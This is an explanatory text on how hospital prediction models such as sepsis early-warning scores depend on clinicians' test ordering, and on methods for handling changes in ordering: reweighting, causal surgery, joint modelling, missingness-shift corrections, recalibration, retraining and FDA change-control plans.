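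In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how well a model can predict from clinicians' actions alone. They used billing records for 42.9 million hospital stays at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. A neural network received the charges from the first calendar day of the stay and the patient's age, sex and other details known on admission. The table compares the network's AUROC with the best published results from models that used full records.

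| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charges model did well despite some disadvantages. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, it had only half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data. The full-record models had also been tuned to two particular hospitals.

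Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. That is a reasonable minimum, but the comparison doesn't show that the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions. The two kinds of model were tested on different patients, and very ill patients have both more charges and worse results. The charges also included treatments and routine care, so they don't isolate the decision to order a test.

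A further experiment suggests that the meaning of an order depends on its context. A network trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than one trained on all patients. An order that is routine after a heart attack may reflect unusual concern about a different patient.

Such a model could also mislead a doctor. If she orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, she may rule the condition out while the model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. She might then order more tests to find out why the risk is high, which would change the ordering practice that the model learned.

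Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues see uses for models built on clinicians' actions. To plan staffing, a hospital needs to know how ill its patients are, whether or not their doctors already know. Hospitals could also take a second look at cases where such a model's prediction differs from that of a model that reads scans directly.

### A sepsis model before and after the first order

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the problem directly on the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use. The model updates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

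The researchers treated a lactate order, a blood culture, antibiotics and intravenous fluids each as a sign that a clinician might suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and lactate was most often the first. They then evaluated the model three times, each time using patients' highest scores up to a different cut-off time.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
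|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first sign of suspicion, the model's alerts were no more likely to be correct than alerts for randomly chosen patients. AUROC also varied with the type of order, from 0.49 for predictions made before the first lactate or blood culture order to 0.55 for those made before the first antibiotics or fluids.

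The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions". That probably explains part of why its earlier predictions are worse, but earlier predictions are also harder to make. In the sepsis cases, the record contained a median of 22 laboratory and drug orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria.

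To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the criteria to 0.51 for those made before the first sign of suspicion. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 between the same two points, so roughly 0.09 of that drop may come from predicting earlier with less data. The other 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much more the Epic model depended on clinicians' actions than the simple model did.

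An AUROC below 0.5 may partly reflect the scoring method. A patient without sepsis who had none of the four events could contribute scores from a whole stay, typically several days. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, so they had less time to reach a high score.

These results are a good reason to score every early-warning model on predictions made before clinicians act. They are weaker evidence for removing orders from the inputs, because the simple model didn't use orders and still did hardly better than guessing.

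### Cutting the ordering mechanism out of a model

A developer can try to remove only the influence of ordering practice rather than deleting inputs. This requires a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to those it influences. The developer marks each variable whose causes may work differently at another hospital.

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) explains the method with a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but is missing from the records. Prescribing habits vary, so the developer marks aspirin use as unstable.

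An ordinary model learns to use aspirin as a sign of smoking, which may make its predictions less accurate where doctors prescribe differently. Leaving aspirin out is not enough, because prescribing habits also affect how many cancer patients report pain. A method that keeps only inputs with a stable relationship to cancer would have to discard both aspirin and pain, so it would give every patient the average risk.

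The surgery estimator keeps both inputs but cuts the arrows into aspirin use. It calculates the risk as if someone had assigned each patient's aspirin use without regard to smoking:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

The term "do" indicates this imagined assignment. The model can still use aspirin to interpret the pain, since pain despite aspirin may be more worrying, but it no longer treats aspirin as evidence of smoking. Similarly, when a laboratory test is assigned, the order determines whether there is a result to interpret but is no longer evidence of the doctor's suspicion.

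In their 2021 study of ordering changes, Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this idea to sepsis. They first estimated each patient's chance of having a test from sepsis status and demographics. They then trained a random forest, weighting each tested patient by 1 divided by that chance and each untested patient by 1 divided by the chance of not having a test. The table shows the same weighting for the 10,000 patients.

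| | Patients | Chance of what happened | Weight | Weighted patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tested | 800 | 80% | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| Ill, untested | 200 | 20% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Well, tested | 1,800 | 20% | 5 | 9,000 |
| Well, untested | 7,200 | 80% | 1.25 | 9,000 |

After weighting, 10% of tested and 10% of untested patients are ill, so whether the test was ordered does not help predict illness. A model trained on the weighted patients therefore predicts from values alone, giving a risk of 43.8% for a high lactate, 3.6% for a normal one and 10% when there is no result.

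The next table compares the Brier scores of three models without retraining. Lower is better, and predicting 10% for everyone scores 0.090.

| Model | Original practice | Broad testing | Half as much testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate with an indicator | 0.054 | 0.089 | 0.075 |
| Lactate without an indicator, gaps filled with a normal value | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.079 |

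Deleting the indicator makes little difference in any column. The surgery estimator is less accurate than the others under the original practice but much more accurate with broad testing. It does slightly worse than the others when testing halves, because an order is still a strong sign of illness and the estimator does not use it. Its predictions for a given result never change, but its error still grows when more patients have no result.

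### What the graph must get right

The surgery estimator's reliability depends on how accurate its graph is. In the sepsis graph, only sepsis and demographics influenced orders. If vital signs also influenced orders, the weights did not fully remove the influence of ordering practice from the model. This might be one reason the estimator's advantage over the ordinary model was statistically significant only under extreme changes.

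Unrecorded causes of test ordering can make the calculation impossible. For example, mottled skin is a sign of poor circulation, which also raises lactate. If doctors order a lactate test when they see mottled skin but do not record it, the ill patients they test will tend to have higher results than those they do not test, and weights based on illness alone cannot correct for this. An existing algorithm can determine from the graph whether the records are sufficient. If they are not, the surgery method tries smaller sets of inputs and fails only if no set works. The method cannot check whether the developer drew the graph correctly.

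Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the 2018 method, the surgery estimator, on simulated data and bicycle rentals, but not on patient data. In the simulations, ordinary regression was more accurate near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly as conditions moved away from them. For the rentals, they trained on three seasons and predicted the fourth. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of eight tests but was clearly the worst in two, including one where its error was 54.8, against 46.7 to 48.2 for the other methods. The true graph for the rentals was unknown, as it would be in a hospital.

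*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) describes an earlier method that corrects the inputs themselves. The method first removes every input that has an unstable link to the outcome, then puts some back in adjusted form, such as the blood pressure a patient would have had without a drug that lowers it. It requires that the developer know the causal graph, that the records contain each cause whose effect is subtracted, and that those effects add together without interacting.

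Subbaswamy and Saria tried this on 27,633 patients with a blood-clotting result, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects clotting. They made the training data unrepresentative by discarding 90% of the treated patients without sepsis. On similarly distorted data, the method had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.38, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary model. On undistorted data, the method's AUPRC was 0.30 and the ordinary model's was 0.24.

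That experiment changed which patients were in the data, not which tests doctors ordered. The method also seems better suited to drugs than to test orders. A developer can estimate how much a drug changes a patient's blood pressure and subtract that effect, but if no test was ordered, there is no result to adjust.

### Conditions that favour exclusion or use

Leaving out ordering information makes most sense when a model will be used in hospitals whose ordering practices the developer has not seen, or when a test is about to be added to an admission order set. It is also safer when nobody will monitor orders or retrain the model. In these cases, deleting ordering indicators may achieve little by itself, so the developer should reweight the training data if the reasons for ordering are well enough understood. For an early-warning model, the developer should also check the accuracy of predictions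 made before the first order, whichever inputs the model uses.

Ordering information is more useful in a model used only at the hospital where it was trained, if the hospital monitors test ordering and can retrain the model soon after ordering changes. It also suits purposes such as staff planning, where repeating doctors' judgement does no harm. If the recorded data already explain why doctors order a test, leaving ordering information out makes little difference.

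The choice also depends on how long a change in testing would last before the model is retrained. In the 10,000-patient example, the model with the indicator has an error 0.013 lower than the surgery estimator's under the original practice and 0.020 higher with broad testing. Without retraining, the surgery estimator has the lower average error only if broad testing lasts for more than about 40% of the time the model is in use. A hospital could also keep both versions and switch to the surgery estimator when its charts show that doctors have started testing more widely.

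## Modelling the ordering process and adapting to a new one

A developer who keeps ordering information in a model can also train the model to predict the orders. Jeanselme and colleagues did this with DeepJoint, a neural network that uses laboratory tests from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care to predict how long they will survive. During training, it also predicts when staff will next test the patient and which tests they will run. The researchers expected these extra tasks to make the network less dependent on the ordering habits in its training data.

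### How DeepJoint works

DeepJoint processes a patient's tests in order.

1. Each time staff run tests, the network receives the values, an indicator for each test and the time since the previous tests. The last result fills any gap, or the average if there is no earlier result.
2. A shared network combines these inputs with its summary of everything that came before, and produces an updated summary.
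3. From that summary, one small network estimates how soon the next tests will take place.
4. Another small network estimates which tests they will include.
5. After 24 hours, a third small network, S, converts the latest summary h into a risk of death: λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(S(h)). Here λ₀(t) is the baseline risk at time t, which is the same for everyone.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on all three tasks, with most of the weight on survival. The researchers then freeze the shared network and train the small networks a little further. A hospital using the model would need only the survival prediction. *DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that also had to predict the values of the next results.

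The theoretical argument for this design comes from research on networks that learn several tasks at once. A small change in the inputs changes such a network's error by an amount proportional to

√((1 + (M − 1) × ρ) / M),

where M is the number of tasks and ρ measures how similarly their errors respond to the change. With three tasks and ρ = 0, this is 0.58, compared with 1 for a single task. If all three errors respond identically, ρ is 1 and the extra tasks bring no benefit.

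The theorem covers only infinitesimally small changes, and Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small. Even one extra lactate test switches an indicator from 0 to 1 and replaces a filled-in value with a measured one.

### The weekend experiment

Jeanselme and colleagues tested DeepJoint using the difference in laboratory test ordering between weekdays and weekends. Their MIMIC-III data covered 31,692 patients and 21 laboratory tests, and 6,827 of the patients had arrived between 8 pm on a Friday and 8 pm on a Sunday.

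They trained one model on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on the same held-out weekend patients. They measured performance with the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times. The transfer loss is the absolute difference between the two models' C-indexes. They also ran the reverse experiment, testing on weekday patients. Standard deviations are in brackets.

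| Method | C-index at weekends, trained on weekdays | C-index at weekends, trained on weekends | Transfer loss at weekends | Transfer loss on weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.011 (0.009) | 0.004 (0.003) |
| Same inputs, but predicting only survival | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.011 (0.009) | 0.013 (0.004) |
| Sequence of values, ignoring ordering | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.016 (0.012) | 0.021 (0.005) |
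| Hourly averages, ignoring ordering | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.015 (0.011) | 0.004 (0.003) |
| Last values and test counts | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.017 (0.010) | 0.010 (0.004) |

The weekend losses are too uncertain to rank the methods. The researchers calculated each transfer loss by averaging absolute differences over 100 random resamples of the test patients, so it can never be negative and chance alone makes it positive. DeepJoint's loss was 0.011, for example, even though its two models tied at 0.703. For the model that used the sequence of values and ignored ordering, the figures imply a real difference of 0.013 with a standard error of about 0.015, which is compatible with no loss.

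The weekday results are more precise because the models were tested on more than three times as many patients. They support joint modelling, since DeepJoint lost 0.004 and the network with the same inputs lost 0.013. But the model that used hourly averages also ignored ordering and lost 0.004, so the results don't show that ignoring ordering always harms transportability.

A hospital adopting a model would care more about its accuracy after the transfer than about the transfer loss. DeepJoint had the highest C-index in both directions, but led the next best method by only 0.006 at weekends and 0.004 on weekdays. When the researchers split patients at random, so that ordering was the same in training and testing, DeepJoint scored 0.739, below the network with the same inputs (0.744) and the model with test counts (0.748). One version of DeepJoint predicted when the next tests would happen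 but not which tests they would be. Compared with the full model, its transfer loss was the same on weekdays (0.004) and slightly higher at weekends (0.013). Predicting the choice of tests may therefore add little.

The experiment also tested only a mild shift in ordering. It included only patients who had each of the 21 tests at least once in the first 24 hours, so the shift affected how often staff ran a test but not whether they ran it. For example, patients had an average of 3.3 glucose tests on weekdays and 2.5 at weekends. The results therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a hospital began testing people whom it had never tested before. The patients differed too, with 15.2% of the weekend group dying compared with 12.7% of the weekday group.

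### Training on many ordering practices

Training a model at many hospitals is another way to make it less dependent on one hospital's habits. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One model used the latest measurements, including laboratory results and vital signs, and their trends. Another also used the timing and frequency of the measurements.

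Pike first trained both models on 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data. In later patients at the same hospital, the timing and frequency inputs raised AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. At 204 other US hospitals, they made almost no difference (0.819 without them and 0.818 with them).

When Pike trained the models on the eICU database instead, the same inputs reduced the error both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. They still helped in Boston when the eICU training set was cut to 7,762 patients, but adding Boston patients to the original training set gave no clear benefit elsewhere. The variety of ordering practices therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients. But the databases also differ in their patients and in how they define variables, and Pike notes that the study cannot separate these effects.

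### Why recorded gaps are easier to correct

A hospital that has already changed its ordering can use its new records to adapt a model, even before it knows the patients' outcomes. Zhou and colleagues call this domain adaptation under missingness shift. In their setting, the developer has source records with outcomes, from before the change, and target records without outcomes, from after it. The two sets differ only in which values are missing.

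If the records mark which values are missing, and missingness depends only on data that are always recorded, then patients with the same recorded values and the same values missing have the same risk before and after the change. Only the proportion of each kind of patient changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and a developer can correct for it by weighting each patient in the original data by the proportion of such patients after the change divided by the proportion before it.

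At the hospital that decides by temperature, broad testing increases the number of tested patients without a fever from 800 to 7,200, so each of the original 800 gets a weight of 9. Calculating the weights doesn't require outcomes from the target. The weights mainly help simple models, since a flexible model with enough data would predict the correct risks without them.

This does not work if the records show "normal" and "not measured" in the same way. Suppose a model's only input is 1 if the record contains a high lactate result and 0 otherwise. Of the 10,000 patients in the earlier example, 1,600 would have a high result if tested, and 700 of those are ill. The hospital at first tests a random half of all patients, and later tests everyone.

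| Input | Random half tested | Everyone tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high lactate recorded) | 350 of 800 ill (43.8%) | 700 of 1,600 ill (43.8%) |
| 0 (anything else) | 650 of 9,200 ill (7.1%) | 300 of 8,400 ill (3.6%) |

The risk for patients with a 0 halves, even though the hospital chose whom to test at random. At first, these patients include untested patients, some of whom have a high lactate, but later they include only patients with normal results. Reweighting cannot correct this, because patients with the same input no longer have the same risk as before. With an indicator for whether lactate was measured, the model would have predicted 3.6% for a normal result and 10% for no result, and both predictions would have stayed correct.

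### Two tests that measure the same thing

Zhou and colleagues use a simple example to show how badly an old model can fail. Two tests, X₁ and X₂, measure exactly the same quantity Z, and the outcome Y is Z plus random noise. Z averages zero, and the records also show a zero when a test is missing. In the source, X₁ is missing for a share 1 − ε of patients and X₂ for a small share ε. In the target, these shares are reversed. Something similar could happen if a hospital moved a test from its central laboratory to a bedside analyser and recorded the results under a new name.

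The best linear model in the source gives the tests these weights:

- X₁: ε / (1 − ε + ε²)
- X₂: (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε²)

With ε = 0.1, the old model's weights are 0.11 on X₁ and 0.99 on X₂. In the target, 81% of patients have only X₁ measured. For such a patient with Z = 2, the old model predicts 0.22, while a model fitted to the target would predict 1.98. The table shows each model's average squared error in predicting Z. Always guessing the average would score 1.

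| ε | Old model in the target | Model fitted to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 |

As ε approaches zero, the old model becomes no better than guessing the average, because it ignores the only test that most patients have.

An old model can also do worse than guessing the average outcome. Suppose X₁ raises the outcome directly but also lowers it by reducing X₂, and the two effects cancel out. A model that has both tests can account for this. If the hospital stops measuring X₁, the model still predicts a low outcome when X₂ is low, even though X₂ may be low only because X₁ is high. With one choice of numbers in Zhou and colleagues' formula, the model's error is five times that of guessing the average.

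These failures depend on the type of model. In a simulation of the two equivalent tests, the unadjusted linear model did worse than guessing, but boosted decision trees did as well as trees trained on the target. The trees could learn to use whichever test was present.

### Correcting a linear model without new outcomes

For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derived a correction that uses unmarked zeros and needs no outcomes from the target. The weights of a linear regression are

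β = E[XᵀX]⁻¹ × E[XᵀY],

where X stands for the recorded inputs. The first term describes how the inputs vary together, so the developer can calculate it from the target records. The second describes how each input varies with the outcome, which is not yet known in the target.

Suppose test j is missing at random for a share mⱼ of patients. Those patients contribute a zero, so E[XⱼY] is (1 − mⱼ) times what it would be in complete data. To convert the source's figure into the target's, the developer must multiply it by

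(1 − mⱼ in the target) / (1 − mⱼ in the source).

The developer doesn't know either missingness rate, because some recorded zeros are true values. But if qⱼ is the share of patients whose true value is not zero, then a share (1 − mⱼ) × qⱼ will have a nonzero value in the records. The patients are the same in the source and the target, so qⱼ cancels out, and the required ratio is the share of nonzero values in the target divided by the share in the source.

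In the lactate example, recorded high results rise from 8% of patients to 16% when the hospital goes from testing half of the patients to testing all of them, so the ratio is 2. The correction therefore doubles the share of patients who have a recorded high result and are ill, from 3.5% to 7%. Dividing 7% by 16% gives a risk of 43.8% for patients with a high result. If 10% of all patients are ill, the other 3% are among the 84% without a high result, which gives that group a risk of 3.6%. Both risks are correct, and the calculation used no outcomes from after the change.

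The correction assumes that values go missing completely at random. If doctors order tests based on signs they don't record, the correction can give impossible answers. When the hospital in the original example moves to broad testing, recorded high results rise from 7.4% to 14.75% of patients. The correction therefore roughly doubles the estimated share of patients who are ill and have a recorded high result, from 5.6% to 11.2%, which is impossible because only 10% of patients are ill. The true share after the change is 6.65%.

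When values become rarer in the target, the developer can instead delete values at random from the source records to match, then retrain any type of model. For example, if the share of nonzero values falls from 20% to 15%, the developer would delete a random quarter of the nonzero values. This method also requires random missingness, and it cannot imitate an increase in testing.

Neither method helped when Zhou and colleagues predicted deaths at two hospitals in eICU. For a model moved from the second hospital to the first, AUROC was 0.593 without adjustment, 0.540 with the linear correction and 0.555 with random deletion. The researchers note that patients probably differed between the hospitals and that doctors may have chosen tests according to each patient's condition, so the methods' assumptions probably did not hold.

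### Seeking predictors that hold under any pattern

In *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to prepare a model for a change in missing values without data from the target. Their method, StableMiss, relies on the result that the best possible predictor stays the same under an ignorable shift. A developer could in principle learn a separate predictor for each pattern of missing values, but there are far too many patterns.

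StableMiss uses two connected networks instead. One receives only the pattern and sets the weights of the other, which makes the prediction from the values. In the example with two equivalent tests, when only one test is present, StableMiss could give that test a weight of 1. Its predictions would stay accurate after the hospital switched tests.

The training data may not be enough for the network to learn this. If staff always ordered two tests together, many different parameter values would fit the data equally well, and some would fail when staff ordered one test without the other. StableMiss therefore weights the training examples to make the inputs and missingness indicators as uncorrelated as possible. In a simulation, the gap between the model's error and that of the best possible predictor was on average 55% smaller with full use of this weighting than with the next best version.

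Zhu and colleagues tested StableMiss on simulated data, house prices, handwritten digits and traffic speeds, but not on hospital data. Only the traffic data had a natural shift. The share of missing values fell from 37% in the first half of the year to 23% in the second, possibly because the city had installed more and better sensors. StableMiss had an error of 11.84, compared with 13.97 for the next best method.

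StableMiss would not solve the problem of doctors ordering tests based on signs they don't record. In the 10,000-patient example, the true risk among patients with a normal lactate falls from 12.9% to 3.8% when testing becomes broad. These patients have the same recorded values and the same pattern of missing tests in both cases, so no single prediction can be right both before and after the change.

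The decision trees in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* can also fail when a data-collection rule changes. They learn to use an input mainly for patients who are likely to have it recorded. For example, a tree might use lactate only for patients with a fever, because a protocol requires the test for them. If the hospital dropped the protocol, the tree would still need lactate for those patients, but the value would often be missing.

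### Recalibration, fine-tuning and retraining

Once outcomes from after the change are available, a hospital can update its model in several ways.

| Update | What it can repair | Outcomes needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Predicted risks that are too high or too low | Fewest, since it estimates only one or two numbers | Shortest |
| Fine-tuning | Also how the model combines the features it has already learned | More, depending on how much of the network changes | Intermediate |
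| Full retraining | Also the features themselves, and inputs whose meaning has changed | Most, unless older records are still useful | Longest |

All three require observed outcomes, so even a simple update to a model that predicts death within 90 days needs at least 90 days of follow-up.

Recalibration changes the predicted risks but adds no information about the patients. In the 10,000-patient example with broad testing, the model that uses only the order predicts 31% for each of the 9,050 tested patients, of whom 950 (10.5%) are ill. Recalibrating this group lowers every prediction to 10.5%, which matches the proportion who are ill but still does not distinguish them from the other tested patients. Because the model raises an alert only above 20%, it would now raise none.

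Recalibrating all patients together can also make some predictions worse. The table shows the model that uses the lactate result and an indicator. The recalibration adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction so that the average predicted risk is 10%.

| Lactate in the record | Old prediction | After recalibration | True risk with broad testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75.7% | 46.7% | 45.1% |
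| Normal | 12.9% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| None | 2.7% | 0.8% | 5.3% |

The predictions for tested patients are now nearly right, but the prediction for untested patients is less accurate than before. The risk for untested patients rose when testing became broader, while the risk for tested patients with a given result fell. Recalibrating the two groups separately would correct all three predictions. Even then, the model's AUROC would be 0.79, compared with 0.85 under the original practice, and retraining could not improve on this without new inputs.

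Separate recalibration takes longer for the smaller group. If the hospital admits 500 patients a week, it needs about two weeks of data on tested patients to estimate their average risk to within two percentage points (with 95% confidence). It needs about ten weeks for the untested patients, plus the time for outcomes to become known.

### How well updates restore accuracy

Pike compared recalibration with retraining by randomly deleting measurements from eICU records. The table shows how much the timing and frequency inputs changed the model's log loss, an error measure that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. Negative numbers mean the inputs helped. With complete records, the change was −0.0040.

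| Measurements kept | No update | Recalibration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.0007 | −0.0023 | −0.0038 |
| A quarter | +0.0050 | −0.0002 | −0.0041 |

Retraining restored the benefit of these inputs both when half of the measurements remained and when Pike instead deleted the last 12 hours of measurements. Recalibration clearly restored it only in the first case, and the inputs still made predictions worse in the second.

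However, retraining the model with a quarter of the measurements raised its log loss on complete records by 0.0175, which is more than the benefit that retraining had restored. A hospital that retrained its model during a brief supply shortage might therefore need to return to the old one afterwards.

Pike also tried blending the predictions of the models with and without the timing and frequency inputs, fitting the blend on 10,909 patients with known outcomes. The coefficient on the model with these inputs fell from 0.50 on complete records to 0.26 with half of the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter. Blending gave a lower error than recalibrating that model alone, so a hospital that keeps both versions may be able to use them together. All of these results come from simulated deletions, most of them random, so they are more relevant to a broken data feed or an indiscriminate cut in testing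 than to doctors becoming more selective.

Fine-tuning can fail if the unchanged part of the network depends on the old ordering practice. This might explain why fine-tuning did not help at the Toronto hospital that had cut its BNP and D-dimer tests, where Subasri and colleagues retrained only the last layer.

Developers can also create a new shift while updating a model. Catoire and colleagues warn that this can happen if developers fill gaps in the training records with measurements that will not be available when the model is used. For example, if an evening lactate result filled a gap in the data for a prediction made at noon, the retrained model would depend on results that doctors do not yet have.

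### When a model learns from its own influence

Jeanselme and colleagues point out that adopting a prediction model can change how clinicians order tests. If the hospital later retrains the model, the new records will partly reflect the model's own alarms.

Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients introduces a model based on vital signs. It flags 2,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill, and staff give all 2,000 a lactate test. Among the patients it doesn't flag, doctors continue to test 80% of the ill ones and 20% of the well ones.

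| | Before the alarms | With the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients tested | 800 | 500 + 400 = 900 |
| Well patients tested | 1,800 | 1,500 + 1,500 = 3,000 |
| Risk if tested | 31% | 23% |
| Risk if untested | 2.7% | 1.6% |

If the developer adds lactate orders to the model and retrains it on the new records, it learns the risks in the last column, which are correct only while the alarms continue. If the hospital switches the alarms off during a software upgrade, the risks return to 31% and 2.7%, and the retrained model underestimates both. A new version that flagged different patients would also change who gets tested, so retraining might always lag behind changes in test ordering.

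Test counts could create a more direct feedback loop. If a model predicts higher risk for patients who are tested more often, its alarm may lead a nurse to repeat a test, and the higher count may raise the predicted risk again, even if the result is normal.

Outcomes can change too. If an alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the retraining data will include a case in which the warning signs did not lead to harm. After enough such cases, the retrained model could stop raising the alarms that had helped patients.

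Hospitals could reduce the problem by recording why doctors order each test. In the example, if doctors would have tested the same share of flagged patients without the alarms, the risk is 31% among the patients they would have tested anyway and 8% among those tested only because of an alarm. A model that could distinguish the two groups would not have to average their risks. Hiding the alarms for a random sample of patients would show how doctors order tests without them, but some of those patients might miss a useful warning.

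So far, the evidence for this loop is mostly indirect, such as the timing of lactate orders around BEACON's alarms.

### US rules on planned updates

Updating a model can also require permission. In the United States, the FDA reviews some prediction models as medical devices, and a change to such a model may need a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way for manufacturers to get certain updates approved in advance. The plan has three parts:

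- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device application. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) says the plan should contain a limited number of specific changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that it should state what triggers retraining and whether an update applies everywhere or only at particular sites. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

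A plan of this kind covers changes to the software, not to a hospital's ordering practice. If a hospital adds lactate to its admission order set, the model stays the same and there is no update to approve. But the plan could cover how the manufacturer responds to such a change. For example, the manufacturer could propose to recalibrate the model at any hospital where the lactate order rate moves outside set limits, provided that the new version passes specified tests on local patients. It would make sense to limit the update to that hospital, because sending it to every hospital could harm predictions where ordering had not changed.

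In a somewhat similar FDA example, described by the device developer StarFish Medical, a manufacturer of intensive care monitoring software may retrain its model on new data to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin. If a change is not in the plan, or the manufacturer cannot follow the agreed methods, the FDA presumes that the change needs a new submission.

A large change in ordering could put an update outside the plan even if the manufacturer had anticipated the change. In the 10,000-patient example, the model with lactate results raises 180 false alarms under the original practice. With broad testing, it raises 810 at the same threshold, even after retraining. If the plan allowed no increase in false alarms, the retrained model would not meet its requirements. Adding a new input, such as the reason for each order, would also need a new submission unless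 the plan already included that input.
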